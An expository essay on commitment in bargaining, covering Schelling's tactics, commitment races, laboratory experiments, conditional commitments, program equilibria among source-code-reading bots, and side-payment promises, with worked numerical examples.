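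Reputation can also make a demand firm. A union that deals with many companies can argue that a concession to one would weaken it with all the others, an argument unavailable to a company with a single plant. A motorist's threat to sue after an accident is weaker than his insurer's, because the insurer has a reputation to protect in later accidents. But this works only if outsiders learn both the original demand and the final terms, so a party with no outside audience of its own may insist on secret talks.

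These tactics can turn an apparent weakness into an advantage. If a man knocks on the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, Schelling thinks he is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

Game theorists call the party that commits first the leader and the party that responds the follower. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that in two-player games the leader does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the same game played simultaneously. The basic reason is that the leader can always commit to her strategy from a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply to it. If he has several equally good replies, he might pick one that is worse for her, but she can usually prevent this by adjusting her strategy slightly. She has to be able to commit to a randomized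 strategy, though. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a leader who could only commit to a single move would lose, because the follower would choose the move that beats it.

Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, gives an example in which the leader gains a lot. She chooses the row:

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
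| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If both choose at the same time, she plays a, which is best for her whatever he does, so he plays B and she gets 2. If she commits to b, he switches to A and she gets 6, while he still gets 1. She can do better by committing to play a and b with equal probability. He is then indifferent between A and B, and if he chooses A she gets 6.5. Slightly more weight on b would make him strictly prefer A. His payoff, however, falls to 0.5 under the equal mix.

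Conitzer is mainly interested in what the follower can observe. In the security problems he has in mind, an attacker watches guards for weeks before acting, so the guards can build a reputation for a particular patrol pattern. If the follower can't tell a from b, or c from d, the leader can't credibly commit to b, because the follower would never catch her playing a instead. The best she can get then is 3.5, by splitting her choices between a and d while he splits his between A and B.

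In some games the follower gains more than the leader. As von Stengel points out for two similar firms under standard assumptions, the follower either earns more than the leader or earns less than if they had moved at the same time. Both results are easy to produce:

- Two firms with no costs choose quantities, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at once, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one commits first, it produces 6, the other cuts back to 3, and they earn 18 and 9.
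- Two firms with no costs choose prices, and each sells 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If they choose at once, each charges 4 and earns 32. If one commits first, it charges about 4.29, the other charges 4.07, and they earn about 32.1 and 33.2.

Firms that compete on quantity therefore both want to go first, and firms that compete on price would both rather wait.

When two people divide a fixed sum and would have agreed anyway, whatever one gains by committing comes from the other. But sometimes they fail to agree because one distrusts how the other will use their freedom to choose, and then a commitment can help both. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) analyzes a proposer, such as a division manager, who knows which policies are feasible and proposes one to a responder, such as head office. The responder can approve it or keep the status quo, which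 is worth 0 to both.

Their main example has eight feasible policies. A policy with value x gives the proposer x and the responder 2 − x. The values are random with an average of 1, so a typical policy benefits both, but a policy with a value above 2 harms the responder. The responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal. Otherwise she knows only that the proposer has made one.

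The proposer can be greedy and offer his favorite policy, or he can offer his favorite among those that benefit both. If the responder always approved proposals she couldn't evaluate, he would be greedy so often that she would lose by approving. If she always refused them, greedy proposals would never pass, so he would offer only policies that benefit both, and she would do better to approve. In equilibrium, she approves 17 percent of the proposals she can't evaluate. He offers a policy that benefits both 84 percent of the time, but only 34 percent of his proposals pass.

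| | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody commits | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Proposer commits to offering only policies that benefit both | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Proposer lets chance pick the policy | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The proposer gains by giving up his greedy option because the responder no longer has to guard against it. He would even do better if the choice were made at random. Ali and colleagues show that the responder can gain from commitment too. If she commits to refusing more of the proposals she can't evaluate, he has less reason to be greedy, and in some examples he gains as well. The proposer's gain from commitment disappears once she can evaluate proposals often enough, because she then approves the ones she can't evaluate.

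### When both sides can commit

Schelling next supposed that people who use the binding oath have to bargain by letter. An oath takes effect when its author signs it, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer may sign a letter committing him to pay no more than $16,000 while a letter committing the seller to accept no less than $19,000 is already in the post. Neither can withdraw, so there is no sale, although any price between $16,000 and $19,000 would have suited them both.

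Each side has to consider that the other may already have committed. A party known to be unreachable has an advantage, because no message can deter it from committing. The other party knows that it can prevent a stalemate only by not committing. Schelling adds that a party that can't communicate may also gain by pretending not to know that it can't, since the other side may then hold back for fear that the first party will commit unwittingly.

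*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) surveys models that grew out of this problem. In the demand game, both parties name a share at the same time, every demand is a commitment, and there are many equilibria. Vincent Crawford's 1982 model lets each party decide whether to attempt a commitment, and in its simplest version an attempt succeeds with a fixed probability. Success can be uncertain because, for example, a government that moves soldiers into disputed territory may not know in advance how humiliating it would be to withdraw them. In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen modified the model so that attempting a commitment slightly lowers a party's payoff. Both parties then attempt to commit, and each demands the most that an uncommitted opponent would accept. If both attempts succeed, the result is a conflict that neither party wanted.

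Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the Ohio River Valley, where the French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts in the 1750s to support their claims. Decisions by people on the spot led to a clash between their forces, and neither government found it possible to back down.

### A worked example

Suppose Ann and Ben must divide a sum of 1. Each can try to commit to taking everything, without knowing what the other is doing. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the other's. If only one of them is committed, the other concedes, since refusing would gain nothing. If both are committed, they get nothing, and if neither is, they split the sum equally.

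If Ann attempts and Ben doesn't, she gets everything with probability q and half otherwise, so she expects (1 + q)/2 and he expects (1 − q)/2. If both attempt, Ann gets everything when only her attempt succeeds and half when both fail:

q(1 − q) + ½(1 − q)² = (1 − q²)/2

With q = 0.6 the payoffs are:

| | Ben attempts | Ben refrains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann attempts | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.80, 0.20 |
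| Ann refrains | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Ann gains q/2 by attempting if Ben refrains, and q(1 − q)/2 if he also attempts. Both amounts are positive whenever q is between 0 and 1, and the same is true for Ben, so both attempt. With probability q² (36 percent here), they destroy the whole sum.

Ann's expected share is 0.80 if only she can commit, 0.50 if neither party can, 0.32 if both can, and 0.20 if only Ben can. The same is true for Ben with the roles reversed. If both have the power to commit, both would gain from its abolition, but each may still want it, because a party that gave it up alone would reduce its expected share from 0.32 to 0.20.

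Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, sketches an argument from Ellingsen and Miettinen for why bargainers demand everything instead of, say, 70 percent. Suppose commitments always succeed and cost a little to make. Ben has no reason to commit to half or less, since he would do at least as well by staying flexible and would avoid the cost. So Ann can assume that he will either stay flexible or commit to more than half. Instead of committing to 70 percent, she could use a random device that commits her to everything 70 percent of the time and leaves her flexible otherwise. Against a flexible Ben, committing to 70 percent gives her 0.70, while the device gives her 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 on average. If Ben has committed to more than half, committing to 70 percent gives her nothing, while the device sometimes leaves her flexible and able to take what remains.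 The device also costs her less on average, so a moderate commitment is never her best choice.

### What the result depends on

The calculation assumes that attempting a commitment costs nothing. If each attempt costs c whether or not it succeeds, the game changes as c rises. At q = 0.6, Ann gains 0.30 before costs by attempting if Ben refrains, and 0.12 if he also attempts.

- If c is below 0.12, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each party ends up with 0.32 − c.
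- If c is between 0.12 and 0.30, the game is Chicken. Each party wants to attempt only if the other doesn't.
- If c is above 0.30, neither attempts and each gets 0.50.

In the Chicken range, the parties may disagree about whether to abolish the power to commit. With c = 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which Ann tries to commit and Ben refrains. Ann expects 0.60 and Ben expects 0.20, so Ann would vote to keep the power. In another equilibrium, each tries to commit with probability 5/9 and expects 1/3, so both would vote to abolish it.

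A small charge, c, for committing leaves both parties worse off. As c rises from 0 to 0.12, both still attempt to commit, and the charge reduces their results from 0.32 to 0.20. Beyond that point, if they play the symmetric equilibrium, their results improve as c rises but stay below 0.32 until c reaches about 0.19.

The parties must also be unable to see each other's commitments in time. Suppose attempts are free again, but Ann goes first and Ben learns whether she has succeeded before he decides. If she has, he concedes, and if not, he makes an attempt of his own. Ann now expects 0.68 and Ben 0.32, and they never destroy the sum. Ben expects exactly what he did when they moved together, and Ann gains everything they save by avoiding conflict. If a fair coin decided who went first, each would expect 0.50 ex ante, just as they would if nobody could commit. But without some outside rule about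 the order, both will try to be first, and they may end up with two letters in the post again. (Agents that can only reason about each other, without communicating, may face a similar race.)

Both parties also need to be about equally good at committing. If Ann's attempts succeed 80 percent of the time and Ben's 20 percent, she expects 0.72 when both attempt and he expects 0.12. Ann would object to abolishing commitment even though they waste 16 percent of the sum on average. Schelling thought such differences were common, since a democratic government, for example, may find it easier or harder than a dictatorship to bind itself through public opinion.

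Two further assumptions are that Ann and Ben can't reopen talks after finding that they have both committed, and that they would agree without any loss if neither could commit. If people who stay flexible often fail to agree, as they do in many experiments, abolishing commitment would help less.

Even when both parties would favor abolishing such tactics, they may have no opportunity to agree on it. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the parties can't meet beforehand to rule the tactics out, because they are part of the bargaining itself. Schelling is a little more hopeful about cases where both sides fear that publicity will lock them into incompatible positions. They may then try to enforce an agreement to negotiate in secret.

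### When conflict is more costly

Baliga and Sjöström show that the parties can become less careful when conflict would be worse for them. They let each party's cost of attempting a commitment vary, and assume that each knows only its own. Suppose these costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.4, attempts succeed with probability 0.6, and conflict leaves each party with 0.3. A committed party can then claim 0.7, because the other would rather fight than accept less than 0.3. By their formula, each party attempts to commit about 25 percent of the time and the chance of conflict is 2.3 percent.

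If conflict leaves each party with only 0.1, a committed party can claim 0.9. Because a successful commitment is now worth more, each party attempts one about 44 percent of the time. The chance of conflict roughly triples, to 7 percent, and each conflict does more damage.

In all these versions, a party has less to gain from attempting if the other is attempting too. This can change if a successful move brings an advantage in fighting, as when a country occupies high ground. Baliga and Sjöström show that if the advantage is large, each party may want to attempt only if it expects the other to. For a range of costs, there are then two equilibria, one in which both attempt and one in which neither does. The parties could then avoid conflict without abolishing anything, if each trusted the other to hold back.

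### Weak and revocable commitments

Many announced commitments are barely binding. In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance that his government would back down on pensions and labor issues. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that violated almost all of his "red lines" in return for an 86 billion euro rescue package. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why negotiators make such announcements when most observers don't expect them to hold.

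In Tatur's model, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and may try to commit to it. Each can see that the other has tried, but not whether the attempt worked, and attempts rarely succeed. If the proposals are incompatible, a party that isn't committed chooses whether to insist or compromise. When both compromise, they settle on a price between the two proposals.

The seller can raise the compromise price by asking for a little more than the buyer offers. But if she asks for too much, the buyer will prefer to insist on his own price, despite the small risk that she really is committed. The same limit applies to the buyer's offer. As the chance of real commitment approaches zero, the two proposals converge and the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution. Conflict becomes very rare, but the ability to commit still affects the price. If the parties are equally good at haggling and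 care only about expected money, a seller whose attempts to commit succeed three times as often as the buyer's gets three quarters of the gains from trade.

Crawford's model can't produce this result, because it assumes some division for when neither party is committed. The example of Ann and Ben has the same limitation. As q falls toward zero, each expects close to half, but only because the example assumes that flexible parties split equally.

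A party may also be able to break its commitment, but only at a loss. A union leader who settles for slightly less than he demanded may be embarrassed, and one who settles for much less may lose his job. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, models two parties who announce demands for shares of 1. If the demands add up to more than 1, each party decides whether to stick to its own demand or accept the other's offer. A party that accepts incurs a penalty of k times the amount by which the demands exceed 1. The value of k can differ between the parties, and each party knows both values.

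In this model, at least in equilibria without randomization, the parties' demands add up to exactly 1, so nothing is wasted. Suppose k = 1 for both and Ann demands 0.9. If Ben demands 0.3, their demands exceed 1 by 0.2. Accepting Ann's offer would leave him with 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so he prefers to stick to his demand even if they both end up with nothing. Ann would get 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 by accepting his offer, so she gives way. Her high demand leaves Ben so little that he would do worse than nothing by conceding, which makes his commitment firmer than hers.

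Several divisions are possible in equilibrium, within these limits on the ratio of party 2's share z₂ to party 1's share z₁:

k₂/(1 + k₁) ≤ z₂/z₁ ≤ (1 + k₂)/k₁

With k = 1 for both, party 1 can get anything from a third to two thirds. If her k rises to 2, the range becomes one half to three quarters, so she gains from finding it harder to back down. If k = 10 for both, each gets between 48 and 52 percent. Because both parties know these costs before making demands, conflict does not arise. In Crawford's full model, the parties learn their costs of backing down only after making their demands, so they can misjudge how much to demand.

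### Commitments in repeated and group bargaining

Ann and Ben bargain only once. In Pei's model, two parties divide a sum in every period. Their latest division becomes the status quo, which they follow whenever neither commits. In each period, either party can pay a small cost to commit to demanding at least half. If their commitments are incompatible, both lose that period's sum.

If today's division had no effect on later talks, the parties would never commit to anything less than the whole sum. Their payoffs would total at most 1 per period, although equal shares would give them a higher total because of how they value money. Pei shows that when divisions set precedents, patient parties with small costs commit to exactly half in almost every period in some equilibria.

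A party that is sure the other will commit to half would rather stay flexible and save the cost of committing. But if it did so regularly, the other party could claim the whole sum and turn that division into the new status quo. In equilibrium, each party therefore nearly always commits to half, but occasionally demands everything or stays flexible. Here the power to commit protects each party against a bad precedent. Pei shows only that such equilibria exist, so the parties might still end up in a worse equilibrium.

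Commitments may also lapse after some time. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models two parties who begin by committing to incompatible offers and then wait until one of the commitments decays. This is a war of attrition, in which conflict harms the parties by delaying agreement. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the final terms.

With three or more parties, much depends on how many must agree. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) let each member of a group attempt to commit to a minimum share before every round of talks. A randomly chosen member then proposes how to divide a sum. If the proposal fails, the group tries again in the next round, when the sum is worth less to everyone.

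Under a unanimity rule, there is always an equilibrium in which agreement comes late because all members try to make extremely aggressive commitments, each betting that everyone else's attempt to commit will fail. If attempts succeed rarely enough, every equilibrium of the kind studied involves delay. Even if everyone started with compatible demands, at least one member would ask for more, hoping to take what becomes available when the others' attempts fail. The larger the group, the more reliable commitments have to be for an equilibrium without delay to exist.

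The problem disappears under any majority rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all but one member to agree. A proposer can then leave out the member with the highest demand, so members compete to demand less. Two people bargaining with each other can't use this remedy, because each needs the other's consent. Larger groups can, but a majority may then adopt a proposal that harms the member it leaves out.

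### Laboratory tests

Experiments give only partial support to the idea that people use commitments aggressively. In an ultimatum game in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders could announce a minimum acceptable offer and set their own penalty for accepting less. Fewer than 40 percent chose a penalty high enough to make the announcement fully credible, even though proposers were more likely to offer more when responders did. In an earlier experiment, Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy tested Schelling's advice about bargaining through agents. They found that either party benefited from sending a delegate whose incentives the other side could see.

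Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, compared one-sided commitment, two-sided commitment and no commitment. In Jena, Germany, 288 students played 16 rounds, with a new partner each round. In each round a proposer and a responder divided 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. One third of the students played an ordinary ultimatum game. In another third, the responder could first make a binding commitment to refuse anything below a certain amount, and the proposer saw the commitment before making an offer. In the remaining third, both could make such commitments at the same time.

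If players care only about money, the proposer should take nearly everything in the ordinary game. A responder who can commit should demand 10 euros and leave the proposer with 2. Letting the proposer commit too shouldn't change this, because the proposer does at least as well by waiting to see the responder's demand and then claiming the rest.

In the experiment, responders did commit, but mostly to demanding about half. Their average commitment was 6.4 euros, and none demanded 10. When both could commit, proposers committed too, and by the late rounds nearly everyone on both sides had settled on 5 or 6 euros. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate that by the last round, responders earned about 3.6 euros in the ordinary game and about 6 euros in each of the commitment games. Proposers' earnings didn't differ significantly. Responders gained mainly because agreement was more frequent. The agreement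 rate was 21 percentage points higher than in the ordinary game when only responders could commit, and 26 points higher when both could.

This looks very different from what happens to Ann and Ben, but the two situations differ in important ways. The students' commitments never failed, so they had no reason to gamble on the other side's attempt failing. An equal split also gave them an obvious pair of compatible demands, and they had 16 rounds to learn to use it. The ordinary game was already wasteful, because proposers often offered less than responders would accept.

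Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities best explain why the responders were so moderate. If a responder demands nearly everything, the proposer may refuse out of resentment, while a demand for half gives both a fair outcome. Information may also have played a part, since a commitment revealed the responder's minimum before the proposer made an offer, while in the ordinary game the proposer had to guess it.

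People may not think much about the risk that both sides will make incompatible commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen note that in a later version of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, responders committed in much the same way whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to. In Chlaß and Miettinen's own experiment, however, responders demanded slightly less (about a third of a euro) when proposers could also commit.

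*To Commit or not to Commit?* (Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann, 2014) reports another experiment, which tested a model of two parties negotiating over how to pay for a public good. One party can commit before the talks, and neither knows the other's costs. The model predicts that the commitment makes agreement less likely. The effect on agreement was no longer statistically significant after the analysis allowed for people who weren't simply maximizing their own payoffs.

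## Commitments that depend on what others commit to

When Ann and Ben commit to demands, neither demand depends on what the other person has committed to. Commitments can also depend on each other, as when a contract binds each party only if the other signs it. Such commitments matter most in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose Ann commits to being friendly in Myerson's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Ben sees this before he chooses. He would get 30 by being friendly and 50 by being aggressive, so he is aggressive and she gets nothing. If she commits to aggression, they both get 20. Committing to a random mixture doesn't help her either, because aggression is better for Ben whatever she does. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that a conditional commitment can overcome the dilemma but an unconditional one can't.

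If Ann could wait to see what Ben does, she could commit to copying him. Ben would then get 30 for being friendly and 20 otherwise, so he would be friendly. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Howard in 1971 studied games of this kind, in which only one party at a time can respond to the other's action. But if Ann and Ben act at the same time, neither can wait, so each commitment has to depend on the other.

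Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate this with a divorce. Each spouse can hire a lawyer, and lawyers know what type the other lawyer is. A tough lawyer is aggressive toward everyone. A flexible lawyer is friendly toward another flexible lawyer and aggressive toward everyone else. Either spouse can also go without a lawyer, and the other side then can't tell in advance what he or she will do. With Myerson's payoffs, and Ann's payoff first, the game is:

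| | Ben: flexible lawyer | Ben: tough lawyer | Ben: friendly, no lawyer | Ben: aggressive, no lawyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann: flexible lawyer | 30, 30 | 20, 20 | 50, 0 | 20, 20 |
| Ann: tough lawyer | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 50, 0 | 20, 20 |
| Ann: friendly, no lawyer | 0, 50 | 0, 50 | 30, 30 | 0, 50 |
| Ann: aggressive, no lawyer | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 50, 0 | 20, 20 |

Suppose Ben hires a flexible lawyer. Ann gets 30 if she does the same. If she hires a tough lawyer, or acts for herself and is aggressive, Ben's lawyer is aggressive too, so she gets 20 instead of the 50 she would get if his lawyer stayed friendly. If she acts for herself and is friendly, she gets nothing. She therefore hires a flexible lawyer, and the same reasoning applies to Ben.

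Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for Ann than her other options, whatever Ben does. But mutual aggression is still an equilibrium. If she expects Ben to be aggressive without a lawyer, a flexible lawyer gains her nothing.

### Avoiding circular commitments

Commitments that respond to each other can contradict each other or leave the outcome open. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both parties commit to doing what the other does, they could both be friendly or both be aggressive. If one commits to copying the other, who commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions honors both commitments. Howard dealt with this by building an infinite hierarchy of rules, each responding to the other party's rule one level below, but his theory was complicated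 and had few applications.

In Kalai and colleagues' simpler solution, a commitment device is anything that chooses an action on a party's behalf. It can respond to the other party's device but not to the action that device produces. For example, a shop's advertisement must determine exactly one price for each advertisement a competitor might publish. If two shops both state a price of $500 and promise to undercut the other's stated price by $50, both sell at $450.

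Cooperation between the committed parties can harm everyone else. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when sellers promise to match their competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price can become the best strategy for all of them.

### Programs that read each other's code

A computer program can also serve as a commitment device. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a model in which each party submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then acts on the party's behalf. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a combination of programs in which no party could do better by changing only its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a program can cooperate (be friendly) if the other program's code is identical to its own and defect (be aggressive) otherwise. If both parties submit this program, each gets 30. If only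 one of them switches to a different program, that party gets at most 20.

This program is fragile because an extra space in one copy causes defection. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes made a similar objection to the devices of Kalai and colleagues, which cooperate only with the exact devices used in the equilibrium.

A program can avoid this by running the other program and copying what it does. But if both programs do this, they run each other forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. When two of these meet, the chain ends after 20 runs on average, always in cooperation. A party whose program always defects gets 50 only 5 percent of the time and 20 otherwise, or 21.5 on average, so it would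 do better to cooperate.

Another approach uses proofs. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. If the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot. But it is hard to see what happens when DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, since each copy will cooperate only if it first finds a proof that the other will.

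Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that the two copies cooperate if the maximum length is large enough. Their proof uses Löb's theorem from mathematical logic. Roughly, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. "DupocBot cooperates with its copy" is such a statement, because if it had a short enough proof, DupocBot would find the proof and cooperate. Oesterheld shows that programs of this kind also cooperate with the program that sometimes copies, so the parties don't need to agree on a method in advance.

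CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that DupocBot exploits CupodBot, and that two CupodBots defect against each other if their maximum proof length is large enough. These results are hard to guess because CupodBot sounds more generous than DupocBot. Both results follow from a symmetry between the programs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot, and turns each proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. Since two DupocBots cooperate, two CupodBots must defect. By the same symmetry, a DupocBot and a CupodBot must do opposite things. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so DupocBot must defect while CupodBot cooperates.

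Duclaux and colleagues also calculated the equilibria of a game in which each party chooses one of eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. Mutual cooperation was worth 2 to each party and mutual defection 0. The equilibria fell into three groups: both parties always cooperate, both always defect, or they cooperate 11/18 of the time, for an expected payoff of 3/2 each. The researchers then simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common. All the populations they sampled became fully cooperative, but with a different set of ten programs, 2.5 percent did not.

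All of this depends on each party being able to see what the other has committed to. Duclaux and colleagues consider parties that can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other party but acts differently. If both can do this, the equilibria without randomization have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect.

### Which payoffs can be sustained

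Conditional commitments can sustain much more than mutual cooperation. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem that applies to any two-party game with finitely many actions. It resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but the parties play only once.

Let u₁(s) and u₂(s) be the two parties' payoffs when they take the pair of actions s. Let v₁ be the lowest payoff to which party 2 can hold party 1 when party 1 responds as well as possible:

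v₁ = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are strategies, which may be random, and v₂ is defined in the same way. The theorem says that there is a set of commitment devices with which the parties can get the payoffs x₁ and x₂ in some equilibrium if and only if:

- x₁ = Σ γ(s) u₁(s) and x₂ = Σ γ(s) u₂(s), for some lottery γ that gives each pair of actions s a probability γ(s);
- x₁ ≥ v₁ and x₂ ≥ v₂.

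The devices are voluntary, so either party can ignore them and simply play the original game.

In the proof, each party submits a contract (a description of a lottery γ), a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the contracts are the same, the devices use the fractional part of the two numbers' sum to draw a pair of actions from the lottery. As long as one party picks its number at random, the other can't influence the draw. If the contracts differ, both parties take their fallback actions, which they chose to hold each other to their minimum payoffs, v₁ and v₂. A party that departs from the expected contract therefore gets no more than its minimum. The same punishment supports every contract that gives each party at least its minimum, which is why there are so many equilibria.

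In Myerson's Prisoner's Dilemma, each party's minimum payoff is 20. Both can get 30, but in another equilibrium they are both friendly two thirds of the time, and Ann is aggressive while Ben is friendly the other third. Ann's expected payoff is then about 36.7 and Ben's is only his minimum of 20, so she gets all the gains from cooperation.

The lottery matters more in another example. Two parties each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. By using the lottery to decide who gives way, the parties can divide the 10, on average, in any way from 8 and 2 to 2 and 8. In Tennenholtz's equilibria, the parties can only randomize separately, so sometimes both fight or both give way. The best equal payoff is then 3⅛ each on average, instead of 5.

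### Choosing among the contracts

The parties still have to choose a contract. In the game of fighting or giving way, suppose Ann and Ben can each sign one of three contracts, which divide the 10 in different ways. If they sign different ones, they fight:

| | Ben signs "7 for Ann, 3 for Ben" | Ben signs "5 each" | Ben signs "3 for Ann, 7 for Ben" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann signs "7 for Ann, 3 for Ben" | 7, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
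| Ann signs "5 each" | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Ann signs "3 for Ann, 7 for Ben" | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 7 |

Each contract is Pareto efficient, and it is an equilibrium for both to sign it. Conditional commitment removes Ann and Ben's reason to fight once they have signed the same contract, but they still disagree about which contract is best. If each signs only the contract they like best, both end up with 2.

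Kalai and colleagues recognize this difficulty. They compare the parties to a buyer and a seller in a real estate office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale takes effect only if both sign the same one. The buyer and seller would be unlikely to choose the same contract without talking, but Kalai and colleagues think that talking, even if it isn't binding, would make agreement fairly likely. This is plausible when both mainly want a sale, but talking may not settle how to divide the gains.

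Some of the added equilibria are worse than any equilibrium of the original game. In the territorial dispute used earlier to illustrate Chicken, either country can limit the other's payoff to 1 by mobilizing. Conditional commitments can therefore sustain a contract under which the countries toss a coin to decide whether both mobilize or both refrain. Each country's expected payoff is then 1, for a total of 2, while every equilibrium of the original game has a total of at least 3.

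One possible remedy is to restrict the available commitments. Kalai and colleagues suggest looking for sets of devices whose equilibria are all efficient, or even fair. In *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) proves that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve efficiency. But someone has to choose the protocol, and parties who disagree about the division may also disagree about which protocol to use.

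### Promises to pay

A commitment can also depend on the outcome, as when someone promises a payment if another person acts in a certain way. If only one party can make such commitments, it can gain from them, much as a leader gains from committing to a strategy. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) gives an example in which a leader who commits to both a randomized strategy and payments raises her payoff from 0 to 1/3. The follower's payoff falls from 2 to 2/3, so their combined payoff falls from 2 to 1.

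Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that an efficient equilibrium of a game can disappear when both parties can promise payments. Each party uses its promises to steer the other toward an outcome that is better for itself, even if that outcome lowers their combined payoff.

In October 2026 Geffner found a similar problem in games between an informed adviser (the sender) and a decision-maker (the receiver). Before the sender learns anything, either party can promise to pay the other, or to destroy some of its own money, depending on what turns out to be true and what the receiver does. We can read the main example as a sale. A product is equally likely to be sound or defective. The shopkeeper will know which and can advise the customer. With the shopkeeper's payoff first:

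| | Customer buys | Customer declines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound product | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Defective product | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

Without any promises, the shopkeeper always wants a sale, so her advice is worthless. The customer expects 2 if he buys and 1 if he declines, so he buys. Their payoffs add up to 6, the highest possible total.

Now suppose they make promises at the same time. The shopkeeper promises to destroy 5 if the customer buys a defective product, and the customer promises to destroy 12 if he does. The shopkeeper would now lose by selling a defective product, so she advises honestly and he follows her advice. She expects 2, he expects 3, and the total falls to 5. The total falls because the customer declines defective products, which saves him 2 but costs her 4. Neither of them ever destroys any money.

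The shopkeeper would prefer the original situation, but she can't restore it by withdrawing her promise. In this equilibrium, the customer ignores her advice if either of them makes a different promise. If she withdrew hers, his would still be in force, so he would expect −4 from buying and 1 from declining, and he would decline. To persuade him to buy, she would have to pay him 5 on average, while sales bring her only 4. She therefore keeps her promise and expects 2. If the customer withdrew his promise instead, he would buy without advice and expect 2 rather than 3.

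This can't happen if only the shopkeeper can make promises. Geffner proves that the parties' total is then at least what they would get from the best single action, taken whether or not the product is sound. Here that action is to buy, which gives a total of 6. In the general proof, the sender promises to pay the receiver just enough to make this action his best choice without advice. She also promises to destroy money after other actions, so that she ranks the actions in the same order whatever she learns. Her advice then reveals nothing that would change the receiver's mind. In the example, the shopkeeper can secure 4 for herself this way, and the customer can always get 2 by ignoring her.

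The guarantee returns if both can make promises but the shopkeeper goes first. When they commit at the same time, the customer's promise to destroy 12 stays in place whatever she does. If she goes first, he sees her promises and makes only those that benefit him given hers. To get a different result, he would have to pay her enough to change which actions she prefers. She can make the differences between her payoffs so large that the payment would cost him more than he could gain. If she also pays him slightly more than he needs to take the intended action, she can get as close to 4 as she likes.

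The order in which they commit also affects the best they can achieve:

| Who commits | Lowest total in the example | Does every such game have an efficient equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both at once | 5 or less | No |
| Sender first | 6 | No |
| Receiver first | 2 | Yes |

Geffner uses a game in which the sender and receiver always want opposite actions to show the limits of letting the sender commit first. The sender gets 3 from her preferred action, and the receiver gets 2 from his. Always taking the sender's preferred action would yield a total payoff of 3, but the total is at most 2.5 whether the sender commits first or both commit at once.

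Committing in small steps can also help. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) study a process in which parties promise small payments in stages and vote after each stage on whether to continue. Because no stage changes the payoffs much, the parties can still punish anyone who departs from the plan. They stop once the outcome they want has become a Nash equilibrium. Under certain assumptions, the parties can reach the highest possible total payoff this way, if it makes all of them better off than in their original equilibrium.

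### Disclosing private information conditionally

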